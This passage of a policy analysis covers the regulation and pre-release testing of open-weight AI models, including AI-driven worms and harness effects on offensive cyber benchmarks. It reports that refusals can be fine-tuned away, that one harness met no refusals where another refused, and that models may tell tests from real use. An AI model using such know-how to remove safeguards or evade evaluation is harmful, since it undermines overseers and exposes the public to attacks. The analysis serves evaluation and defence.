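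Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) accept much of this but think lawmakers are wrong to regulate models above a certain size. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, they argue that the law should instead cover large AI companies as a whole. Their sample wording applies to anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI.

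Compute thresholds were already missing important models by September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model trained to reason before answering. It did better than many much larger models at mathematics and coding, but its training almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP. Models like this also improve when they have more time to work on an answer, and that computing does not count as training.

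Ball and Ramakrishnan add that training compute is difficult to define. A regulator has to decide whether to count the compute used when one model generates training data for another, when a training run fails, and when a model continues to learn while people are using it. Two states could decide differently, and a company could arrange its training to stay just below the threshold.

If a law applied only to models with dangerous abilities, a company could avoid regulation by not looking for those abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan see different problems with regulating every use of AI. A Texas bill from 2025 would have required businesses to write risk plans for AI systems that affected access to jobs or services. On their reading, a small business might have needed a plan just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Users also can't do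 much about a flaw that entered the model during training.

They compare AI companies to banks. A regulator can approve a drug as a product because it stays the same after it leaves the factory, but a bank's products can become dangerous overnight if the bank is badly run. Some of an AI company's risks don't come from the properties of any one model. An employee might sabotage its safety systems, a rival might steal a valuable training method, or the company might combine several small models into a system more dangerous than any of them.

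SB 53 already moves partly in this direction. Its $500 million threshold applies to the company, and it requires whistleblower protections and checks on the company's own use of its models. But its main duties still apply only if the company trains a model using more than 10^26 FLOP.

A company-based rule could do more about worms than the existing thresholds. Google, Meta and Alibaba publish many of the most popular small open-weight models, and each probably spends well over $1 billion a year on AI. A law covering all their AI work could require them to test a 27-billion-parameter model before publishing it, however little compute its training took. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not recommend particular duties, but a law using their trigger could include this one.

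### Open weights and divided responsibility

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that safety often depends on the systems and processes around a model. They expect frontier companies to build and control most of the widely used systems and processes, at least for the foreseeable future. This seems right for services such as ChatGPT and Claude, but it does not hold for the Toronto worm, where the developer supplied only the model. Once the developer has published the weights, supervising the developer more closely does not affect how an attacker combines them with a harness and somebody else's computers.

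A spending threshold also exempts smaller developers, which is one of its attractions, but they may still publish models capable of running a worm. A company like Z.ai, which published GLM-5.2, could be below the threshold or beyond the practical reach of a US regulator. The EU can fine a foreign provider, but it may struggle to collect if the company has no office or customers in the EU.

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, raise a related objection, that rules based on models largely depend on closed models staying ahead of open-weight ones, which are harder to control. Better harnesses and more computing power at the time of use, which they call "non-model gains", can narrow that lead. Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, want to keep rules for models and add rules for companies, deployed systems, AI agents and cloud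 services.

Making developers liable for everything people do with their models would close some of the gaps. But the developer of an open-weight model cannot check its users or stop an attack, so its surest way to avoid liability would be to stop publishing weights. Hospitals and lawyers that run models privately would then have fewer to choose from, while attackers could keep using the models they already had.

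A narrower duty would hold developers responsible for what they could have found out before release. The law could require a large company to test each open-weight model for the ability to run a worm, whatever its training compute, and to explain why publishing it was reasonable. This would not affect models that are already public or developers that ignore the law. But the company would have to do this while it could still withhold the model, which none of the three laws clearly requires for a model as small as the one in the example.

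## Safety checks before model weights are released

Until a developer publishes a model's weights, it alone controls the model and can retrain it, limit who uses it or keep it closed. A developer that delays can still publish later, but it can't recall the copies once the weights are public. EU and US laws on developers mostly leave the decision to publish to the companies, so the detailed advice on how to make it is voluntary.

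The fullest advice is in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026 by Tse, Galeev and colleagues at Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai. It takes a developer through six stages, from identifying threats to sharing out duties after release. Z.ai published the GLM-5.2 model that directed the worm in Anthropic's test, and it has an interest in rules that let it go on publishing models.

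### Why safeguards in the weights do not last

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals with a little extra training. Someone can also remove them by accident while adapting the model with harmless data. Some models have few refusals to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it.

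Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive retraining, a property they call tamper resistance. The developers often report that their safeguards withstand thousands of training examples or more. But Casper and colleagues, who reviewed the field's open technical problems, found that the best safeguards tested by other teams held for only several hundred steps of hostile training. Even thousands of steps may take a few minutes and cost tens of dollars. The methods that last longer also tend to make the model worse at ordinary tasks.

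Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better, because extra training cannot easily bring back knowledge that the model never had. In biology, one team did this for less than 1 per cent of the cost of training the model, though its filter also removed many harmless documents. A filtered model can still use a textbook that someone gives it. Casper and colleagues also say it is still unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, which draws on much the same knowledge as defending a network. So although filtering is the most durable safeguard available, it may not work against an AI-driven worm.

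### Identifying threats and setting thresholds

Tse and colleagues start by asking how publication changes a model's risks. One skilled person can remove the safeguards and share the result with everyone else. There is also a risk of accidents. If thousands of products use the same model, they all inherit its flaws, and a corrected version helps only the businesses that install it.

They leave out loss of control, meaning AI systems that act against their operators' wishes, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. The Toronto worm would still be covered because a person would have to launch it, but a model that began to copy itself without instructions would not be.

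The developer then sets a threshold for unacceptable risk, using four considerations:

- where people will run the model, and whether anyone can supervise them
- who might misuse it, from ordinary users to well-funded teams
- what it can do once a capable attacker has altered it
- how well society can withstand the harm.

A model is too dangerous to release when the combined danger from the setting, the likely attackers and the model's abilities exceeds what society can absorb. A model that could run a worm might therefore be too dangerous to publish today but acceptable once most home devices are secure. An open-weight model should also reach this threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because no vendor can catch misuse.

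Tse and colleagues give no formula for combining the four and call instead for an overall judgment. Two careful developers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and a developer keen to publish could easily justify doing so.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, suggests that developers describe the attacker they have in mind before they run any tests, much as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a trial. The description would cover six attributes, including the attacker's technical skill, money and available time. This would make it harder for a developer to find a worrying result and decide afterwards that no realistic attacker would get that far.

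### Testing the worst version of a model

Users can alter an open-weight model after its release, so its developer can't test a final version as the developer of a closed model can. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to attack their own model before release, by retraining or otherwise altering it, and to measure what the altered versions can do. Outside auditors would need full access to the weights to check the results.

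The developer also has to estimate marginal risk, which is the danger a release adds beyond what people can already do with other models and tools. A model that outperforms the best closed models would get the most intensive tests and an outside audit. One well below them would need only a simplified evaluation.

This sliding scale saves effort but works poorly for decentralised threats. Neither the Toronto worm's model nor the small Qwen model in Palisade's tests was close to the best closed models of 2026, so neither would have received much scrutiny. The framework formally covers only models near the frontier, leaving roughly the same gap as the compute thresholds in the EU and US laws.

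Tests also provide better evidence of danger than of safety. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may not show up before release. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests of an AI system "cannot show that it is safe."

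### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, which the company had earlier postponed, citing safety, is the best-documented example of worst-case testing. That October, Casper and colleagues examined ten of the most downloaded families of open-weight language models and found that gpt-oss was the only one whose developer had reported such tests.

To simulate a well-equipped attacker, OpenAI's researchers retrained one version of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at tasks relevant to creating a biological threat, and let it browse the web. They trained another version on hacking puzzles, in an environment where it could write and run code.

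They then compared the retrained versions with other models. Both did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in biology and cybersecurity. The researchers concluded that, compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology but did not substantially advance the frontier. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a biology test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's open-weight models did about as well as gpt-oss.

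The comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it looks because OpenAI could monitor o3's users and close their accounts. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should reach the threshold at a lower level of ability. If they are right, an open-weight model could score below a closed model with an acceptable rating and still reach the threshold.

The comparison with other open-weight models has a different weakness. Suppose six developers release models in turn, each slightly more capable than the last. Every developer can truthfully say that its release added little, even though the sixth model is much more dangerous than the first. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend from time to time, as well as each release.

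OpenAI's tests could also use only the tools available in August 2025. OpenAI gave its models a browser and a coding environment, but no test before release can include a harness written later. Retraining shows what an attacker can get by changing the weights, but other people can keep improving the harness for as long as copies of the model exist. In both the Toronto and Anthropic experiments, improving the harness got more out of a model without retraining it.

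Tse and colleagues recommend retesting a model whenever its tools or abilities as an agent change. A bad result could lead the vendor of a closed model to restrict access, but for gpt-oss, whose weights are already public, it could only lead to a warning.

### Deciding how to release

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones after testing. A developer may publish a green model in full and must withhold a red one. Yellow models are the difficult cases. The vendor of a closed model could manage one with identity checks and filters, but the developer of an open-weight model has to limit access to it, such as by offering it only through its own service or letting only approved researchers download it.

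Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026, citing dual-use risks. It let selected security partners examine the model first, then opened access more widely, and published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. In October 2025, Casper and colleagues had found no mention of staged release in any of the technical reports they examined, so this was a change in practice.

But the weights did eventually become public. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page listing the research group's findings, includes a test from 29 October in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. The model did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Z.ai's evaluators may have known about this ability and judged that the benefits of release outweighed the risk. Outsiders can't tell whether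 they did, because Tse and colleagues describe the stages of the release but not what the tests found.

*Beyond the Binary*, a July 2025 paper by researchers at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes similar tiers but gives outsiders a larger role in setting them. Government AI safety institutes would develop the risk thresholds and test methods with experts in fields such as biosecurity. Most models would stay open. If a model crossed a threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, as is already the case for UK Biobank's medical records. Others could use it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that does not expose the weights. The most capable models might never qualify for any open tier.

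Limited downloads work only if everyone who receives a copy keeps it private. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. A sandbox or hosted service avoids this problem because the weights stay with the developer, but researchers can't study or alter the model as freely.

### Who is responsible after release

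Once a model is public, Tse and colleagues divide the remaining work among the businesses and people who handle it.

| Party | What it should do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Publish test results, track incidents and plan for emergencies | It cannot see or change downloaded copies |
| Adapter, who retrains the model | Check how the changes affect safety | Someone removing refusals on purpose will not do this |
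| Host, such as Hugging Face | Check who downloads risky models and monitor altered versions | People can share copies elsewhere |
| Application builder | Add filters and monitor its own users | Someone building an attack tool will leave these out |

The host is the most useful of these for stopping casual misuse, since most people download models from a few large sites. But hosts have trouble knowing what they distribute. Hugging Face had more than two million public models by 2025, and thousands of the text models in circulation are versions that someone retrained to disable the safeguards.

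Better tracking of released models would help, though more with finding out where a dangerous version came from than with preventing an attack. Researchers can sometimes identify the original behind a modified model by comparing their weights, but Casper and colleagues estimate that doing this for every model on a hosting site would take millions of comparisons. Developers can also put a hidden mark, or watermark, in a model, but ordinary changes such as compression can make current watermarks undetectable. Neither method shows what someone does with a model on a private computer.

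China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025, and the framework concentrates on this later stage. According to Tse and colleagues, it calls on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks and their security responsibilities, and specify prohibited uses. Their bibliography cites version 3.0, from September 2026, so the advice may come from either version. These measures inform people who want to behave well, but they give a developer less help than the three zones do in deciding whether to publish. Unlike the approach in *Beyond the Binary*, they do not restrict who gets the weights.

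Many developers do not state which uses they prohibit. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 21 per cent mentioned an acceptable use policy in their documentation. About 61 per cent came with permissive licences, such as Apache 2.0, which grant such broad rights that a separate list of banned uses may have no legal force. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, but their documentation and licences do not mention it.

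### How far open-weight models are behind

How much defenders gain from any delay depends partly on how soon open-weight models match the best closed ones. In early December 2026, the gap in general ability was about three months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had reached earlier. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

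The gap in cybersecurity appears to be wider. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October, Barry found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, in July. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it reported that GLM-5.2 was further behind on long simulated network attacks than on short security tasks.

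| Date and source | What the tests measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026, AISI | Short security tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| July 2026, AISI | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| October 2026, Barry | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| December 2026, Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| December 2026, Raschka | General ability | Ergo | 177 days |

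The figures come from different tests, so they do not show whether the gap is growing. AISI's own results do suggest that it narrowed from the six to ten months seen through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have already seen, so public tests may understate how far open-weight models lag.

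AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time. When a closed model becomes much better at finding software flaws, its vendor can watch for misuse and give defenders access, so that they can find and fix flaws in their own systems before anyone can download a model with the same ability. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking ability that AISI had seen. With a lag of six or seven months, open-weight models would have matched them in October or November, although AISI cautioned that earlier gaps could not predict how soon this would happen.

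Six months helps a company that can find its vulnerable machines and update them quickly, but it does little for the owner of a TV box that no longer receives updates. The Firefox test also shows that users can have less than six months to update once a fix is published, because the fix can show an attacker where the flaw is before they have installed the new version.

The lag applies to the best open-weight models, which are usually too large for a home computer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer GPU matched the best closed models within a year. Defenders may therefore have somewhat longer to prepare for a worm that runs entirely on captured gaming PCs. But they have no time left to prepare for abilities that published models already have, such as those the Toronto worm relied on.

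When an open-weight model catches up, it may also be much cheaper to use. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

### Would restricting release help?

The main argument for restriction is that a delay gives defenders more time and testers another chance to find a problem. Ordinary users have to wait, but most can get similar help in the meantime from a closed service or an older open-weight model.

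*The Open-Weight Paradox*, by Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, warns that restriction drives people to less visible suppliers. It cites a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using banned AI tools, and a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. Both examples show people evading controls, but neither concerns model weights. The stronger version of the argument is that if careful developers stop publishing weights, businesses may switch to models that were tested less.

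That could happen quickly, because businesses have other reasons to want open-weight models. The head of the software company Kong says in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that use of these models has surged because flagship models are "too expensive."

Gomes also objects that restriction would concentrate power. Only 39 countries have public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer GPUs. Most governments cannot train a leading model, so without open weights they would have to rent one from a foreign company. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes tools communities have built for themselves, including speech models for the Māori language and an app that diagnoses diseased cassava plants without an internet connection. Holding back a few highly capable models would probably not affect projects like these, which use small, specialised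 models. It would matter more to a government or security team that wanted to run the best available model on its own machines.

In practice, no country can decide for the others. Mozilla reports that Washington "debated a ban and declined it" in the summer of 2026. That June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that governments could no longer keep powerful hacking abilities away from criminals. This was premature, because governments could still delay criminals' access to the most powerful abilities. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

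An American ban would have delayed very little, though. On Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model was 84 days further behind than the best Chinese one, so anyone who lost access to Ergo could have downloaded a more capable model from Moonshot. The decisions that matter most are those of the few leading open-weight developers, which in late 2026 were Chinese. GLM-5.3 shows that such a company will sometimes choose to delay a release. How much time a delay gives defenders depends on the company's competitors. If Z.ai held a model back for three months and Moonshot published an equally capable one after three weeks, defenders would gain three weeks.

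## Testing the harness together with the model

While Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3, it could test the model as much as it liked, but only with harnesses that existed at the time. Some researchers therefore want testers to assess deployed systems, including the model, the harness and a stated amount of computing power, and to repeat the tests as harnesses improve. Guan and colleagues called for such tests after their worm experiment.

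### Non-model gains

AI companies' safety policies mostly assume that training determines what a model can do, which would let a developer measure a model's abilities before release and rely on the results afterwards. Goemans and colleagues argue that this assumption is becoming less true because of non-model gains, which are improvements that don't come from a better base model. They group these gains by source, and each source can lead a developer to underestimate its model.

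Inference gains come from using more computing power when the model runs, for example by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. A developer has to limit the computing power it uses in tests, and a user may be willing to use more. Small models can sometimes catch up with larger ones this way. One method of combining a model's answers brought a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 level with OpenAI's o3-mini. The open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

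Systems gains come from what people add to a model after its standard training, including tools, instructions, teams of cooperating agents and extra training for a narrow purpose. In 2024 Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, became the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown software flaw. A developer's staff can try only a few harnesses before release, but thousands of people may try others afterwards. Designing a good harness takes skill, but anyone can copy it once it is public.

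Asset gains come from combining a model with something its developer doesn't have, such as classified data or specialised equipment. A spy agency might connect a model to its private collection of undisclosed software flaws, and the developer would have no way to test the result. Goemans and colleagues find the size of these gains hard to estimate for the same reason. They cite earlier research in which specialised data improved performance by the same amount as using a thousand times more training compute. But few organisations hold such assets, so these gains matter more for state attackers than for ordinary criminals.

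Embodiment, which means putting a model in control of a robot, may become important later. A false statement about where a person is standing causes no physical injury by itself in a chat program, but a robot arm that relies on it could injure someone. A developer that tests only the model's text would miss this danger, because it depends on the arm's strength and speed. Goemans and colleagues also expect problems from models that keep learning in use, because a test result might describe a version of the model that no longer exists.

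### Puzzle-game scores in different harnesses

Some of the clearest evidence about harnesses comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games published by the ARC Prize Foundation. The games have no instructions, so an agent must work out the rules and the goal by playing. A score of 100 per cent means the agent finished every level at least as efficiently as a human baseline. Testers can run the same model on the same games with different software around it, though the games have nothing to do with hacking.

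*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, describes the foundation's two harnesses. The standard one lets a model carry forward any notes it chooses to keep. The other, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent with the standard harness and 100 per cent with the adapter, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8 and 97.5 per cent.

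The choice of harness also changed which model came first. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2 per cent. But ARC Prize's overall results list GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent and Fable 5.2 at 97.7 per cent, and Fable's higher score must come from a different set-up. A regulator that looked only at the standard results would have thought Fable 5.2 was the more capable player.

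A better harness does not have to cost more to run. The earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent for about $26,000 with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent for about $19,000 with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the model still scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to none.

Part of the difference comes from a handicap in the standard harness. According to The Decoder, the harness discarded the reasoning of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, and the model scored only 7.8 per cent. The result puzzled OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explains that they tripled the score by keeping the reasoning and condensing the history.

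Zeng, Wang and colleagues, who work outside OpenAI, did better still with the harness described in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. It has the model write each game's rules as a program and check the program against what happens in the game. With this harness, Sol scored 95.35 per cent on the public set of games, compared with 13.3 per cent in an official run. They raised the score partly by rerunning the weaker games at a higher reasoning setting and keeping the better result, but they didn't change the model's weights. They could do all this without OpenAI approving or knowing about it.

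In response to OpenAI's July results, ARC Prize said it uses the same harness for every model to keep comparisons fair. That makes sense for comparing models, but assessing how dangerous a model could become requires its score with the best harness an attacker could get. It would be sensible to publish both scores.

All of these models are closed. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, used an open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and compressed it to run on a single workstation GPU without internet access. The system scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition. When the games came out in March 2026, the best closed models scored under 1 per cent. The harness does not account for all of the improvement, because the model was newer, one of the chosen submissions used retrained weights and the competition had its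 own set of games. Still, less than nine months later, a system that anyone could run privately did well on a test that every leading model had failed.

### Harness effects in cybersecurity tests

The largest reported effect in cybersecurity comes from Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Incalmo*. They built 40 imitation networks of 22 to 50 machines and tested whether AI systems could reach at least one critical asset, such as an important database. Using the same closed model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, the best existing system succeeded in 3 networks and their own harness, Incalmo, succeeded in 37. In Incalmo, the model makes the overall plan and specialised software does the detailed work. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model use.

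The comparison favoured Incalmo somewhat, because Singer and colleagues designed it after studying how other systems had failed on some of the same networks. Incalmo did much worse when another team tried it on a real network.

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran that test in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. With a university's permission, they had AI agents and ten paid professionals look for weaknesses in its computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. The researchers watched the agents throughout and could stop them. They scored each participant's findings on severity and technical difficulty. One agent, Incalmo running on OpenAI's GPT-5, stalled early and found nothing.

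The team's own harness, ARTEMIS, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. That version used several closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It reported 11 weaknesses, of which 9 were real, while most of the professionals made no false reports.

To isolate the effect of the harness, Lin and colleagues also ran GPT-5 in three harnesses. It scored 53.2 points in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in OpenAI's Codex and 19.4 in CyAgent, a research harness. GPT-5 outscored half of the professionals in ARTEMIS and none of them in CyAgent. Much of the difference may come from how long each harness kept working, since Codex stopped within 20 minutes and CyAgent within two hours, while the researchers scored ARTEMIS on ten hours of work.

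The harness also affected refusals. Claude Code refused the task, but ARTEMIS, which used the same Claude model for much of its work, met no refusals. A developer that tests refusals only in its own product could therefore overestimate how often the model will refuse elsewhere.

ARTEMIS made almost no difference on Cybench, a set of shorter security puzzles. GPT-5 solved 48.6 per cent of them with ARTEMIS and 45.9 per cent with CyAgent, a gap that Lin and colleagues attributed to chance. They hadn't expected much improvement, because ARTEMIS helps a model plan and keep track of long tasks but doesn't add security knowledge. A tester who used only short puzzles would have wrongly concluded that the harness was unimportant.

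None of these cybersecurity results involved a model that an attacker could download. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, a study led from Princeton University, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. They tested how much an attacker could improve it with 8 hours on a single H100 data-centre GPU, which cost less than $36, without help from a stronger model. The test consisted of security puzzles from a competition for high-school students.

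They tried five kinds of improvement:

- letting the agent attempt a puzzle several times
- allowing more steps in each attempt
- having the model revise its instructions after a failure
- retraining the model on its own successful attempts
- having the model redesign the agent's workflow.

With the original harness, the model had solved 58 per cent of the puzzles in a single attempt. The best method, revising the instructions after each failure, raised this to above 81 per cent within the budget. However, the improved agent had several attempts at each puzzle, so part of the gain came from trying again.

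The table compares the main results. In each row the model is the same in both set-ups.

| Test | Model | Weaker set-up | Stronger set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games | GPT-6.2 Astra (closed) | 70.3% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games | Gemini 4 Argon (closed) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Imitation networks | Claude Sonnet 4 (closed) | 3 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| Real university network | GPT-5 (closed) | 19.4 points | 53.2 points |
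| Student security puzzles | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B (open-weight) | 58% | Over 81% |

### What an attacker could do with given resources

No test can establish the most a model could ever do, because someone can always try another harness or a larger budget. According to Goemans and colleagues, developers increasingly ask a narrower question: "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" To answer it, testers would first describe a realistic attacker, such as one skilled programmer with $200 and a week to spare. They would then see which abilities they could elicit, or draw out, from the model with the same money and time.

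The standard needs care when the weights are public. An attacker with $200 doesn't have to build a harness if a well-funded team has already published one, so testers should treat every public harness as free and count only the cost of adapting and running it. The timespan is also harder to choose. The vendor of a closed model could plan for the months until its next review and withdraw the model if the results got worse. An open-weight model may stay in use for years, so its developer would have to allow for much more time.

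Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester wants to know how often two open-weight models can take over an isolated imitation network. One attempt costs $1 with the small model and $20 with the large one, which needs more expensive hardware. The tester runs each model 100 times in a basic harness and 100 times in a specialist one. The attempts cost $4,200 in total, including $4,000 for the large model.

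If *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds and the attacker can afford *n* independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A budget of $20 pays for 20 attempts with the small model or one with the large model. A budget of $200 pays for 200 attempts with the small model or 10 with the large model.

| Model and harness (invented figures) | Success in one attempt | At least one success for $20 | At least one success for $200 |
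|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, basic harness | 1% | 18% | 87% |
| Large model, basic harness | 30% | 30% | 97% |
| Small model, specialist harness | 15% | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| Large model, specialist harness | 50% | 50% | 99.9% |

For an attacker with $20, the large model is more dangerous in the basic harness, but the small model is more dangerous in the specialist harness because it is now good enough for repeated cheap attempts to work. If the developer's policy were to withhold any model that gives a $20 attacker more than a one-in-three chance of success, both models would pass when tested in the basic harness and fail when tested in the specialist one.

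In the $200 column, every combination succeeds most of the time, so the tester would need a harder network to tell them apart.

Wei and colleagues distinguish tasks that an attacker can retry from scratch, such as studying a copied program on a private computer, from attacks on live systems that react to failed attempts. If the network's owner notices the first failure and blocks further attempts, only the single-attempt results apply, and in those the large model is ahead in both harnesses. A test plan should include both situations, because a defender who monitors the network could reduce the 96 per cent to 15 per cent.

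The formula also assumes that attempts fail independently. Real attempts often fail for the same reason, in which case a larger budget would help less than the table suggests. Low success rates are hard to measure too. A tester who sees one success in 100 attempts can't rule out a true rate of 5 per cent, and at that rate the small model would succeed 64 per cent of the time for $20 even in the basic harness. The tester should therefore run many more of these cheap attempts before calling the small model safe.

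Wei and colleagues recommend raising the number of attempts and steps until the score stops improving, and publishing evidence that it has stopped. This would prevent a developer from ending a test while the results still looked good. Running these extra attempts and steps is easy enough for puzzles that take a few minutes, but could be expensive for attacks that last for days.

### Official tests of AI agents

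Government testers already use harnesses, usually ones they build themselves. Britain's AISI publishes Inspect, free software that lets testers combine different models, tools and agent programs. In March 2026 AISI reported on seven models that had attempted long simulated attacks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved the results by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. Using more tokens takes money but no particular skill, so a tester who stops at 10 million could seriously underestimate what an amateur with a large budget can do.

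Earlier official tests covered only some of the ways an attacker could improve an agent. Wei and colleagues examined the 2024 test of OpenAI's o1 run jointly by the British and American institutes. The testers gave the model ten attempts at each task and up to 100 steps, but did not have it revise its instructions, retrain on its successes or redesign its workflow.

Much official US work on AI agents focuses on protecting the people who use them. In January 2025 CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, tested how easily an outsider could hijack an AI agent. The strongest existing attack worked 11 per cent of the time, and a new one developed for the test worked 81 per cent of the time. CAISI asked for public comments on agent security in January 2026 and began an initiative on agent standards the following month. Better standards could make a company's assistant harder to hijack,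 but someone writing a worm has no reason to follow them.

The EU's voluntary code of practice comes closest to the standard that Goemans and colleagues describe. Under the code, providers should put as much effort into elicitation as a realistic attacker would and use comparable harnesses and tools. But this applies only to models with systemic risk, so the 27-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would not need such a test.

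AISI and CAISI can test open-weight models without permission, as both did with GLM-5.2 after its release. They could do the same with popular harnesses. It is harder to decide which combinations of model and harness are worth testing and who should act on the results.

### A free harness with no company behind it

Suppose three volunteers maintain a free agent program that people use to sort files, fix code and test their own networks. A new version happens to make small models much better at long tasks, including attacks. The volunteers have no budget for security tests and may not know how to run them safely.

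Goemans and colleagues propose that model developers follow public leaderboards, code repositories and social media for such changes, and retest their models when somebody finds a better technique. This is reasonable for a developer that still sells access to the model. The developer of an open-weight model has less incentive to retest, because a bad result would embarrass the company and it could not recall the copies. A public institute such as AISI would be a better choice to test models and harnesses that nobody controls. It could also compare several developers' models, which no single developer is likely to do fairly.

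The institute could run a short set of tests when a widely used harness changes substantially or a strong small model comes out, and a longer set twice a year. It wouldn't need to test every new version. Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 set a similar interval, calling for a fresh assessment once six months of improvements in elicitation had accumulated. Anthropic chose calendar time because it had no good way to measure how much those improvements added. Six months may now be too long, since GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 was out of date within weeks.

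After a bad result, the vendor of a closed model could block the harness or limit how long an agent can run. For an open-weight model, the institute could warn the volunteers, who might remove a component that was useful mainly for attacks. But the improvement might come from a better memory, which everyone wants, and the old version would still be available.

Defenders would probably gain the most. If the tests showed which common weaknesses the model could exploit with the new harness, companies could fix those first. Security teams could also run the harness on their own networks, as they already do with other attack tools.

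Attackers can learn from a published result which model and harness to download, so the institute could give the details to defenders first and release only a general warning. Researchers have made different choices about releasing their own harnesses. The Toronto team plans to let only vetted researchers apply for access to its worm. Singer and colleagues published their code to help defenders, as did Lin and colleagues. Singer and colleagues also informed the leading AI vendors so that the vendors could watch for this kind of use and build safeguards.

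### How much depends on the base model?

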